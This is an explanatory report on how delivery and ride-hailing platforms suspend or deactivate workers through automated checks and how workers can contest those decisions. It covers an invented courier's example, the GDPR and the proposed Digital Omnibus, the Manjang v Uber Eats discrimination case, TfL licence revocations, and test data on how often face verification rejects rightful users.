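# Contesting automated decisions that cut people off from work

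## How apps decide who may work, and what it takes to contest a decision

Platform work is paid work that a company, or platform, hands out through an app. Taxi rides and meal deliveries are the familiar kinds, but cleaning, care and translation jobs are now handed out this way too. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The platform usually treats these people as self-employed, but the platform's software does much of a manager's job. It matches workers with jobs, sets the pay, rates each job, and controls the account through which all work arrives.

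A platform can suspend that account, which removes access temporarily, often while the platform checks a suspicion, or deactivate it, which removes access permanently. It can also leave the account open but send fewer offers, which costs the worker money without any visible event to object to.

In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group later cleared their names (Simet and Bacciarelli). Roughly one respondent in seven had therefore lost access over an accusation that did not hold up. These are workers' own accounts, and a worker can rarely tell whether software or a person made the decision. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 platform workers and 21 other people involved in the industry in India, and found that the workers believed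 human teams made decisions that algorithms in fact made.

### From login to lockout

Danuta delivers meals by bicycle for a platform. She, the platform and the numbers in her story are invented, but the four things that go wrong for her are the usual reasons workers lose access.

On Monday evening the app prompts Danuta for a selfie. Face verification software compares the new picture with the one photo on file and scores how alike the two faces are. If the score reaches a threshold, her shift begins. Danuta is standing under a street lamp in a helmet, and the score falls short. Failing the rightful account holder is called a false rejection, and passing somebody else is called a false acceptance. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also locks out more rightful holders, so the platform has to choose how much of one error to accept to reduce the other. How often each error occurs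 also depends on the system and the face. Danuta takes off the helmet, tries again and passes, though a few more failures might have got her suspended.

On Wednesday the platform suspends Danuta's account because of her fraud score, a number its software calculates from signals such as the phone's location, cancelled orders and the time between pick-up and drop-off. Danuta has cancelled two orders because the restaurant had shut. Her phone also recorded a position 400 metres from the customer's door when she marked a meal as delivered among tower blocks. Neither fact proves fraud, but together they push her score over the threshold for flagging an account. The account reopens two days later without explanation.

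Then Danuta's rating slips. The platform averages her last hundred customer ratings and expects at least 4.7 out of five. With 93 five-star and seven one-star ratings, her average is 4.72. Another customer, angry about food that left the kitchen cold, gives her one star. That rating replaces an older five-star one, and her average falls to 4.68. Some platforms deactivate workers at such a point. Danuta's moves her down the queue, so she waits longer between orders without knowing why. Such a threshold also affects people who never fall below it. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

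On Sunday a customer reports that his meal never came and that the courier threatened him. The platform suspends Danuta at once and on Tuesday deactivates her for "a breach of our terms". It withholds the customer's name and the order number to protect him from retaliation, so she cannot work out which delivery he meant. Anyone at the platform who opens her file now finds a failed face check, a fraud flag and a poor rating. Each has an innocent explanation missing from the file, and each makes the complaint more believable.

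### Why platforms automate, and why employment law seldom helps

The platform had reasons for each of these checks. People who cannot pass its registration checks, because they are under age or have no right to work, sometimes rent an account from somebody who did, so customers meet a worker nobody has vetted. Other account holders claim pay for deliveries they never made. Complaints of assault or drunk driving call for action within minutes. Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees described selfie checks and location tracking as tools against fraud. They also said sign-up now takes hours rather than days, which leaves more of the checking for later.

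Platforms also automate identity checks because there are so many of them. If a platform collects 100,000 selfies a day and a person needs one minute to compare each pair of faces, the work fills more than 200 eight-hour shifts daily, and software is the only affordable way to do it. This argument is weaker for deactivation, because far fewer cases get that far, and once a suspension has dealt with the immediate danger, there is time for somebody to read the file.

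An employee who lost a job in this manner could usually turn to the law of unfair dismissal, which in many countries requires the employer to have a fair reason and follow a fair procedure, and lets a tribunal order compensation or sometimes reinstatement. That protection attaches to the contract of employment. In Britain, for instance, the Employment Rights Act 1996 gives it to employees only; people in the intermediate legal category of "worker" have a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay but cannot claim unfair dismissal. For a self-employed courier, deactivation is in law the end of a business contract, and the platform wrote the terms on which it may end. (Employee status would help less in most of the United States, where employers may generally dismiss staff without giving a reason.)

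The European Commission estimates that platforms misclassify one in five of their workers as independent contractors, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A new EU directive presumes employment where the platform controls the work. But a courier who first has to win a case about her employment status may wait years for a decision about her account.

### The parts of a fair challenge

Contestability means that a person affected by a decision can, in practice, have it re-examined and, if it was wrong, have it reversed and the harm repaired. Danuta first needs notice of what the platform has decided and when it takes effect. She got none when her orders thinned out. She also needs reasons more specific than "a breach of our terms", so that she can answer them. Then she needs access to the evidence: the rejected selfie, the location log, the ratings, and the text of the complaint. Once she has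 seen it, she needs a chance to answer before the decision becomes final, because often only she knows the fact that would clear her, such as a closed restaurant or a slow kitchen.

Somebody then has to consider the answer. In a meaningful human review, that person has the evidence, time and authority to change the outcome. Many workers get a chat window instead. Kumar and Narayanan found that the Indian workers used chat support more than any other feature, but that it handled penalties and deactivations badly. Workers wanted a person to take over within a fixed time. If the platform's own review (the internal appeal) fails, an external appeal takes the dispute to a court, tribunal or other body independent of the platform.

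A successful appeal should restore more than access to the app. If Danuta regains access after six weeks, she has still lost six weeks' pay. If the fraud flag stays in her file, the next odd location reading may lock her out again.

Scholars disagree about how much of this the word "contestability" should cover. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws on a review of the research literature to define it broadly, as protecting people by ensuring the possibility of human intervention "as part of a procedural relationship" between them and those who control the system. Under this definition, the two sides must exchange arguments, and the reviewer must be able to draw on more information than the system supplied and to change the result, so having an employee at the end of the process is not enough. The paper's framework also provides for representatives who act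 for the worker, challenges by groups, and a right to a new decision, compensation or reversal.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability much more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They distinguish two standards of proof. Evidence meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision, and the triggering standard, which they adopt, if it shows a serious possibility of error that warrants a review. They also separate contestability from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. "Bring your rating back above 4.7 and orders will return" is recourse, and it assumes that the rating was deserved.

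Danuta's fraud flag shows what each definition leaves out. Suppose the platform sends her the location log, and she has a message the customer wrote two minutes after the drop-off, thanking her for the meal. On Huang and Grote's definition, the decision is now contestable because she has enough evidence to justify a review. This holds even if she can only send the message to a chatbot, or to an employee who cannot reopen accounts. Huang and Grote acknowledge that a successful challenge also depends on background conditions such as legal guardrails, but they leave those out of the definition. For them, whether phone location is sound evidence of fraud among tower blocks is also a separate question, about whether the system as a whole is justified.

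Suppose instead that the platform arranges a call with a senior employee who has full power to reopen the account, but withholds the log. Danuta can then say only that she is honest. Alfrink and colleagues would object, since their framework includes explanations that equip a person to contest a decision. But the framework does not specify how strong her evidence must be before the platform has to look again. A courier needs both the procedure in the broad definition and the evidential test in the narrow one.

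Explanations alone will often not produce that evidence. Computer scientists favour the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the result, such as "with $5,000 more income you would have received the loan". Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank's system refuses because of her debt-to-income ratio, which may be out of date or mistyped in the bank's records. A counterfactual reveals the mistake only if it happens to mention the faulty figure. Showing the applicant her record is easier and more certain. The same is true of showing a courier the location log, so a legal right to see the record is unusually valuable.

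### What the GDPR gives a worker

In Europe that right comes from data protection law, which covers people whatever their employment status. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), deals with automated decisions. Britain kept the law when it left the EU and has since amended its version.

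Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. A decision is solely automated if no person has real influence on the outcome. There is a strong case that losing one's livelihood is a significant effect, but it is harder to argue that missing a few orders is. Although the text describes a right, regulators apply it even if the individual hasn't invoked it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes such processing as permitted only where an exception applies.

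There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A platform that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards, including at least the person's right to obtain human intervention from the platform, to express their view and to contest the decision. If the platform relies on an authorising law, that law must itself lay down suitable safeguards.

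Even for the automated decisions it otherwise allows, Article 22 restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. Such decisions can be based on this data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A platform that locks couriers out on a face match alone therefore cannot rely on its contract with them to justify the decision. Consent may not be freely given if couriers who refuse it cannot work.

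None of this applies if a person really took part in the decision, and the platform is the party that knows whether one did. Much litigation is about that question. For example, Uber is challenging a Dutch penalty over account closures, some of which the regulator considers fully automated, according to Netzwoche's *Uber kassiert DSGVO-Busse wegen automatisierter Kontosperren* (2026).

Articles 13 to 15 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* require the platform to disclose that automated decision-making exists and, at least for decisions under Article 22, to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the platform collects data from the worker, Article 14 when the data come from elsewhere, such as a customer's complaint, and Article 15 whenever the worker asks. Article 15 also gives workers a right to a copy of their personal data, however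 the decision was made. The copy must not harm the rights of others, so a platform may have grounds to black out a complainant's name.

| What Danuta needs | What the GDPR offers | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | General information about automated decisions (Articles 13 and 14) | No express duty to announce a particular lockout |
| Reasons | Meaningful information about the logic (Articles 13 to 15) | Certain only for decisions under Article 22 |
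| Evidence | A copy of her data (Article 15) | Must respect the rights of others |
| A chance to answer | The right to express her point of view (Article 22) | No requirement that this come before the lockout |
| Human review | Human intervention by the platform (Article 22) | No definition of adequate review |
| External appeal | A complaint to the regulator or a court claim (Articles 77 and 79) | Concerns breaches of data protection law, not fairness in general |
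| Access and lost pay | Compensation for damage from a breach (Article 82) | No automatic right to the account or to back pay |

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that workers in several countries use the right to a copy of their data as a substitute for discovery, the procedure by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The first platform worker whom an Italian court recognised as an employee had gathered evidence through an access request.

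In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other laws that could make it harder for workers to use data access requests to gather evidence. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) explains that platforms could refuse or charge for access requests they judge abusive, and that their duty to inform people under Article 13 would be narrower where the relationship between the parties is clear. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed wording to cases workers had already won. According to the study, a platform could resist a request on the ground that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

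The contract exception would widen too. At present a platform has difficulty calling automation "necessary" if a human could have made the decision equally well. Under the proposal, that alone would no longer defeat the claim. The study comes from the unions' research institute and predicts how courts would read a text that may still change, but on this point the proposed wording plainly favours the platforms. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament was still debating the package in mid-November. The current articles apply until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

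## Face checks at Uber Eats in Britain: the Manjang case

Workers can contest a lockout under discrimination law as well as data protection law. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier of African descent who delivers for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, lost his account in 2021 and accused Uber of race discrimination before an employment tribunal, which hears workplace disputes in Britain. The two sides settled before trial. Over the two and a half years before the settlement, Uber had to explain, in stages, how a selfie can contribute to someone losing his work.

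### Why Uber began asking for selfies

The checks grew out of a dispute over Uber's ride-hailing business in London. In November 2019 Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's private-hire drivers and operators, refused to renew Uber's licence. According to TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper*, a change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers upload their photos to other drivers' accounts and carry passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber introduced its Real-Time ID Check, which uses Microsoft's face-matching software, in April 2020. Cities Today reported that a court renewed the licence that September on condition that Uber maintain proper systems for confirming who was driving.

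Manjang started on 29 November 2019, when the app did not regularly ask him for selfies, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. The requests increased after Uber began extending the checks to couriers in August 2020.

In *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd and Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2022), the judge summarised the procedure as Uber described it in its defence. The courier takes a selfie and chooses whether software or people will compare it with his profile photo. If he chooses people, three specialists compare the photos, and he fails if at least two of them see a mismatch or think he has photographed a photo. If he chooses software and it rejects him, three people also review the case, so on Uber's account a failure counted only after people had confirmed it.

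After a courier failed a first check, Uber asked whether he had been using a substitute, which it allowed if he registered that person. At the time, a second failure led to deactivation, no matter how long after the first it came. The courier could then ask a unit called the Incident Response Team for a review.

### A dark photo and four logins

Uber's records list 43 checks on Manjang between September 2020 and late April 2021. He chose software for 36 of them and passed every time. He chose human reviewers for the other seven and passed six.

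The exception came on 1 December 2020, when the reviewers decided that Manjang's selfie did not match the photo on file. Uber asked him to register a substitute, he did not, and the failure stayed on his record. If he had registered one, his next failure would have counted as a first, but a courier who has photographed himself has no substitute to register.

Between 27 and 29 April 2021 the app prompted Manjang for five more selfies. On the evening of 30 April Uber emailed him to say it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account, and shortly before midnight it told him he had failed the face check. Manjang replied that he had not shared his account and that "your algorithm by the looks of things is racist". The next morning Uber repeated its decision, citing "continued mismatches". He asked for a person to look at the photos. Ken, a support agent, assured him that Uber would never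 discriminate, ruled out a phone call and upheld the deactivation.

Uber later admitted that it could not tell what review, if any, had taken place before Ken's message. One support team had passed the complaint to another, and neither had sent it to the Incident Response Team. The support staff also could not see the face-check records, so although Manjang had reached several people, none had the evidence needed for a meaningful human review.

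Uber restored Manjang's access on 16 September 2021, after four and a half months. According to Uber, staff reviewing the case could not view the December selfie, for privacy reasons, and so could not confirm the failure. Uber later recovered the picture and concluded that it was dark but probably showed him. It had not messaged him about the reactivation, but maintained that he knew because he went online about half an hour later. He brought his claim on 1 October.

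### Uber's changing explanations

By then Uber had given Manjang several reasons for the lockout, and it gave the tribunal others.

| Date | Uber's explanation |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2021, 9.13 pm | He had shared his account on multiple occasions |
| 30 April 2021, 11.56 pm | He had failed the face check |
| 1 May 2021 | His photos showed "continued mismatches"; then, repeated flags for improper use |
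| November 2021 | Human reviewers had made an error in December 2020, and the system had separately flagged unusual logins on 28 and 29 April |
| After the May 2022 hearing | An automatic rule had combined four suspicious logins with the earlier failed check |

In November 2021 Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim, which a judge may do if it has no reasonable prospect of success. Failing that, Uber wanted Manjang to pay a £1,000 deposit to continue. Uber argued that he was wrong to blame software for rejecting his face, because the log showed that it had never done so. The company conceded that staff had handled his complaint badly and sent him wrong messages, but attributed this to human error unrelated to his race.

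Employment Judge Frazer refused both requests in July 2022. She accepted that the log recorded a single failure, by human reviewers. But she had no document about the unusual logins and no written copy of Uber's procedures, and she could not tell from the log why Uber had told Manjang on 30 April that he had failed a face check. She called the log "only one piece of the puzzle". Uber appealed, and the appeal judge suggested that it first ask her to reconsider.

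*Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd and Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2023) sets out what more had emerged by the time the judge reconsidered her earlier ruling. Uber's Bounce software looked for changes of device and for logins whose places and times suggested that two people were using one account. Under another rule, McFly, four Bounce events plus one past failed face check led to deactivation. Uber argued that this was not fully automated because people had checked the photo, or at least the courier could have chosen to have people check it. The judge nevertheless described the decision to deactivate as automated. She largely confirmed her earlier ruling because Uber's explanations had been inconsistent and it was still unclear how far face checks, whether by people or software, had contributed to the decision.

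If the McFly explanation is right, human reviewers made the decisive mistake when they misjudged a dark photo. Five months later, Uber applied a rule that assumed their judgment was correct. Without that judgment, the four logins would not have triggered the rule. The logins did give Uber a reason to ask whether Manjang was lending out his account. But Uber's lawyers later told the tribunal that it did not accuse him of dishonesty, which is hard to reconcile with an email telling him he had repeatedly shared his account.

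Uber's public position stayed the same. In March 2021 it told ITV News that at least two manual reviews preceded any decision to remove a driver (*Uber drivers claim they were fired after company's identification software failed*, 2021). After the settlement it said that its check "includes robust human review", so that the check did not decide anyone's livelihood without oversight. The December reviewers may technically satisfy the first statement, but Uber's account of 30 April does not describe anyone weighing the old photo against the new logins before Manjang lost his work.

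### What Manjang would have had to prove

Manjang's main claim was indirect race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. Such a claim concerns a rule that applies to everyone but harms one group more than others, and it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

Manjang first had to identify the rule, which the Act calls a provision, criterion or practice. He listed several, including the selfie requirement itself, the use of face-matching software, and deactivation without a person reviewing the photos. Uber replied that it had never required anyone to use the software. He then argued in the alternative that the human checks were discriminatory, either in general or because the reviewers had no training in racial bias. To prove what the rule was, he needed Uber's procedures and evidence about how staff applied them.

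Next he had to show that the rule put black or other non-white couriers at a particular disadvantage. The most direct evidence would have been Uber's pass rates by ethnic group, with separate figures for the software and the human reviewers. In February 2022 his lawyers asked for pass rates and for details of the reviewers' training and ethnic make-up, and they complained that Uber's answers were selective. Meanwhile, they relied on published research. Studies have measured differences in accuracy between groups, but these differences vary from system to system, and a result for one product does not show how Uber's whole procedure treated its couriers.

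Under a Supreme Court ruling, *Essop v Home Office*, a claimant like Manjang need not explain why a rule disadvantages a group, but must show that it caused the disadvantage both to the group and to him. Uber's log was a serious obstacle because it showed that he had passed 36 checks out of 36, which is strong evidence that the software could match his face. Manjang replied that the log left out failed attempts, in which the app rejected a selfie and asked for another. Uber's witness said that these were unclear pictures, with no consequences for the courier. That may be so, but if an app rejects dark faces in poor light more often before any comparison begins, a log of completed comparisons will not show it.

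If Manjang had proved all this, Uber could still have won by showing that the rule was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Keeping unvetted people off the platform is plainly a legitimate aim. To judge proportionality, a tribunal would have wanted to know how many impostors the checks caught, how many rightful couriers they locked out, and whether a phone call or a fresh look at the photos before deactivation would have worked as well. The condition in Uber's London licence would have done little to help the company, since it concerned private-hire drivers and Manjang delivered food in Oxfordshire.

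He also claimed harassment, over the accusation and the repeated checks, and victimisation, which means treating someone badly because they complained of discrimination. Uber called the victimisation claim circular because it had refused to reverse its decision both before and after he mentioned race. The judge thought it at least arguable that his complaint had prevented a proper review, and left that question for trial.

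### The settlement, and who paid for the case

Uber and Manjang settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, so the 17-day trial scheduled for that November never took place. Manjang was still working for Uber Eats when they settled. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*, wrote that "ethnically-biased facial recognition technology" had led to his suspension, but no tribunal found that. The judge had decided only that his claims were not hopeless, and the settlement left unresolved whether the software or the reviewers were biased, or whether any bias led to Manjang losing his account.

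The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) and Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), funded the case. The ADCU also raised money from the public, and the EHRC has a statutory power to give legal help to victims of discrimination. Manjang had solicitors and a barrister for a dispute that was still at a preliminary stage after two and a half years. He said he could not have taken on such a large company without them, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The EHRC's chair, Kishwer Falkner, said Manjang should never have needed a legal claim to understand the processes that affected his work.

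Equality law suited the case better than data protection law. An employment tribunal can rule on discrimination, but Uber's lawyers pointed out that it has no power to decide whether a company has broken the GDPR, and Manjang's barrister said he was not asking it to. The Equality Act also covers people who contract to do work personally, a wider group than the employees who can claim unfair dismissal, although the tribunal had yet to decide whether Manjang belonged to it. Finally, the Act applies whether a person or software makes the decision. A company can defeat a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR by showing that a person made the decision, but when Uber said a person had done so here, Manjang argued that the person's check was discriminatory too.

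Data law still helped him. After the first hearing, he received both Uber's responses to his data request and the information about Bounce and McFly, and the judge allowed him to amend his claim in light of them.

### Failed checks that cost drivers their licences

For some Uber drivers in London, a failed check had consequences beyond Uber. When Uber dismissed a driver, it had to tell Transport for London (TfL), which could revoke his private-hire licence. A driver without a licence cannot work for Uber's competitors either.

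ITV News saw the messages in one such case. On 2 October 2020 Uber told Imran Raja that it had failed to verify his identity for a second time and was ending their partnership. On 21 October TfL revoked his licence with immediate effect, saying he was no longer "fit and proper". About a month after dismissing him, Uber finished a review, took no further action and reopened his account, but he could not use it until TfL restored his licence some two months later. TechCrunch's *Uber under pressure over facial recognition checks for drivers* noted that TfL did so only after the union challenged the revocation. Uber and TfL apologised. Uber blamed "human error" and, Raja said, offered no compensation.

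The ADCU had counted seven such cases by March 2021. In one of them, Uber accused Abdul Kadir Ali of submitting a photo of a photo, and at the time he was appealing to the magistrates to get his licence back. The union's list of its members' cases cannot show how often the check failed to identify drivers, and Uber would not give ITV News that figure.

On 5 July 2021 the City of London Magistrates' Court ordered TfL to give another driver his licence back. He had failed the face check while delivering for Uber Eats, work that needs no private-hire licence, and Uber had also closed his driver's account. The court found that TfL had relied on Uber's evidence alone, without investigating, according to Computer Weekly's *TfL under fire for relying on Uber facial-verification data in licensing decisions* (2021). According to his solicitor's notes of the judgment, the court called the decision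 "perverse and unreasonable". It also ordered TfL to pay his legal costs, which courts seldom order a licensing authority to do.

The same court restored the licence of Abdifatah Abdalla, whom Uber had accused of account sharing after two sign-in attempts from different places. The accusation was based on location data rather than a face check, but the magistrates again found that nobody had investigated. TfL argued that it acts at once on reports of identity fraud to protect passengers. That could justify a short suspension while TfL asked Uber for the two photographs. Instead, TfL treated Uber's conclusion as proof without checking it.

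### More selfies, to stop account renting

Pressure to check riders' faces has grown since. In 2024 Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat promised the government stricter checks on who was working through their apps, as Hogg reported in *A Deliveroo rider bit off a customer's thumb* (2024). A year later *The Sun* found riders renting out accounts for as little as £40 a week, according to BBC News' *Food delivery apps to tighten checks to stop illegal workers*. Ministers summoned the three companies on 30 June 2025, and the government announced the result that day in *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*. Within 90 days Just Eat would move from monthly to daily face checks. Deliveroo and Uber Eats would run more checks, and more sophisticated ones. The announcement included no figures for these two companies, no limit on wrongful lockouts and no mention of appeals.

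Moving from monthly to daily checks greatly increases a courier's risk of losing the account when failures accumulate. Suppose that each check, including any human review, has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly failing the rightful account holder (an invented rate). A courier who takes 12 checks a year has a 1.2% chance of at least one wrongful failure. With 250 checks, the chance is 22%. Under a two-failure rule like the one Uber described, the risk of losing the account within a year rises from about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 38. In practice, the failures would mostly affect couriers whom the system recognises poorly.

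A new law gives platforms another reason to be strict. Since 1 October 2026, the duty to check that people have the right to work in Britain has extended beyond employees to some subcontractors and people who find work through online matching services. The penalty can reach £45,000 per worker for a first breach and £60,000 for a repeat, according to Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026). A business may also be liable for substitutes, and Morgan Lewis' *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules, Part 1* (2026) gives the example of a self-employed delivery driver who sends someone else to do the work. A platform therefore risks a large fine if it lets an impostor through, but faces no comparable penalty for locking out the rightful courier.

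Under the draft code of practice for the new law, face matching remains optional, but a business that uses it for right-to-work checks must go through a registered provider and keep the comparison. Morgan Lewis' *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules, Part 3* (2026) explains the code's one safeguard, which is that if the technology cannot match the worker, the business must give him a reasonable opportunity to prove his identity. This might not have helped Manjang, whose one recorded failure came from human reviewers. It is also unclear whether the safeguard covers the selfies an app requires day after day once a courier has passed the right-to-work check.

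## How often face verification rejects the right person

No platform publishes how often its face checks reject rightful account holders. The available evidence comes from laboratory tests of face-matching software, a US trial of similar commercial products, and surveys of drivers in India, none of which directly measures how often a courier's selfie fails. The best-known findings about bias in face recognition are even less relevant, because they concern a different task or the opposite error, accepting the wrong person.

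### How software compares two faces

The software first finds the face in the selfie and straightens it. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. Developers train the network on many photos so that it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. The similarity score measures how close the selfie's template is to the template of the photo on file.

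The system's owner chooses the threshold the score must reach. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes this choice as a matter of policy. He works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face recognition software.

If scores run from 0 to 100, Danuta, the invented courier, might score 90 in daylight and 72 under a street lamp in her helmet. Her cousin, who wants to use her account, might score 65. A threshold of 70 accepts both of Danuta's photos and rejects her cousin's. At 80 the software rejects Danuta on dark evenings, and at 60 it lets her cousin work. Among hundreds of thousands of couriers, some rightful account holders will score lower than some impostors, so no threshold can judge everyone correctly.

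A false acceptance rate therefore means little without the false rejection rate, and vice versa. Grother notes that Apple puts the chance of a stranger's face unlocking somebody's phone at about one in a million. That is a false acceptance rate, so it doesn't measure how often the phone will reject its owner.

### Verification, crowd searches and liveness

A selfie check is one-to-one verification, since the software compares the courier with one stored photo. A casino looking for known cheats instead compares each visitor with every face on a list, so the chance of a false match grows with the length of the list. In Grother's example, the list holds 500 people and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. Each visitor then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, and a casino with 10,000 visitors a day would wrongly flag about five of them.

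Such a search typically harms people whom the software mistakes for somebody on the list. The US Federal Trade Commission found thousands of these false matches at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. A courier who wrongly fails a selfie check has the opposite problem, because the software doesn't recognise her. Scandals over searches in shops and streets are therefore little help in estimating how often selfie checks go wrong.

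Matching also cannot distinguish a living face from a printed photo, so many systems add a liveness test. The test may require the user to turn her head, or it may check for signs of paper or a screen. It also has to detect false images that attackers feed into the app without using the camera. Liveness tests sometimes accept fakes and reject real people, so a courier whose face matches can still fail because the software classifies her as a photograph.

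Errors at each step of a face check add up. Suppose an app wrongly stops 0.2% of rightful couriers when it looks for a face, another 0.2% at the liveness test and another 0.2% at matching (these rates are invented). About 0.6% then fail the whole check, three times the rate measured in a test of the matching software alone. The courier may see the same failure message whichever step went wrong.

### What the laboratory tests measured

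Much of the public debate goes back to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for other groups. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) points out that the task in that study was to classify people's sex from a photo. Software that mistakes a woman for a man may still match two photos of her correctly. *Gender Shades* gave good reason to test face verification for bias, but it did not measure bias in verification.

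A year later NIST tested face matching, both one-to-one and one-to-many, and compared results by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Part of the work used NIST's collection of 8.2 million police mugshots. According to Grother's summary, false matches were more common among women, East Asians and Africans, and among the old and the very young. These gaps varied substantially between algorithms, so the report advised users to "know your algorithm".

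NIST has kept testing since. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, covers both errors in one-to-one matching. For false acceptance, it compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that lets through 3 in 100,000 such pairs overall. That average conceals wide differences. Grother gives these figures for one algorithm, which the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023:

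| Both people in the pair are | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

Other algorithms behave differently, and some Chinese ones have low false match rates for Chinese faces. With the Innovatrics algorithm, a young Kenyan woman could more easily work on another young Kenyan woman's account than a Polish man could on another Polish man's. Such differences don't lock anyone out directly, but a platform that notices the problem may raise its threshold, one of the remedies Grother lists, and so reject more rightful account holders.

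To measure false rejection, NIST compares medium-quality photos from airport immigration desks with high-quality portraits of the same people, using a stricter threshold of one false match in 100,000. The summary table gives each algorithm's best and worst rates by region of birth, but does not break them down by sex, age or skin tone. Region of birth is a poor substitute for skin tone when checking whether a camera under-exposes dark faces.

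NIST traces false matches and false rejections to different causes. False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are perfect, for example because the training data contained too few faces from one group. False rejections depend heavily on photo quality. They rise when the light is too weak for dark skin or too strong for fair skin, or when the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. A platform can therefore cut false rejections by getting better photos, without changing its software.

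Newer software also helps. In an example from Grother, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match. Grother lists the main remaining causes of false rejection as very poor image quality, long-term ageing, childhood and injury, and warns against keeping outdated algorithms in use. If a platform still runs a company's older algorithm, a good result for the latest one is little evidence of how well the platform's checks work.

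### Why a courier's selfie is a harder test

NIST's one-to-one tests use mugshots and photos from visa applications, border crossings and kiosks, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Officials or fixed cameras take most such photos, but couriers take their own, often at night between orders, with whatever phone they can afford.

Face recognition works within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", a range of conditions for light, sharpness, expression and pose. In his example, the head may turn or nod by only about five degrees. A phone mounted on the handlebars photographs the rider's face from below at a steeper angle than that. Helmets, scarves and other head coverings can hide part of the face or cast a shadow over it. A beard changes the outline of the jaw, and if the reference photo dates from the day the courier signed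 up, the courier's face may have changed in the years since.

Sometimes the software cannot find a face in a photo, so it never makes a comparison. The researchers Smriti Parsheera and Gaurav Jain ran four commercial products on photos of 32,184 Indian election candidates, according to MIT Technology Review's *Uber's Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022). Microsoft's Face, which also powers Uber's check, did worst, failing to find a face in more than 1,000 of the photos, or over 3%. The figure comes from 2021 and does not carry over directly to an app that can ask for another selfie. But a test that counts only completed comparisons would miss such failures, just as Uber's log of Manjang's 36 successful software checks left out any rejected attempts.

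Fatima and colleagues tested the whole verification process. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people across the United States used their own mobile devices to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, which the study anonymized. The participants were who they claimed to be, so the study counted every rejection as an error, whether it came from the document check, the liveness test or the face matching.

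| Product | Rightful users rejected | Groups outside the margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (rejected less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones (rejected more often) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

For Dingo, the rejection rate in both disadvantaged groups was above 21%. Hedgehog, in the last row, shows why equal treatment is not enough. It rejected more than half of its rightful users, and no group stood out. A "None" in the table also does not prove that a product treats everyone alike. Only 576 participants reported skin in the darkest range, so the margins of error were wide, and three other products came close to the upper limit for that group.

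These percentages do not measure how often couriers fail their daily checks. Couriers show no document after signing up and can often try again after a failure, whereas the participants were not told whether they had passed. On the other hand, the results leave out everyone who gave up partway, perhaps because they could not get the technology to work. At least three of the five products used matching algorithms from NIST's testing programme, so a tested algorithm does not guarantee that a product that uses it will work.

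### Small error rates over a year of shifts

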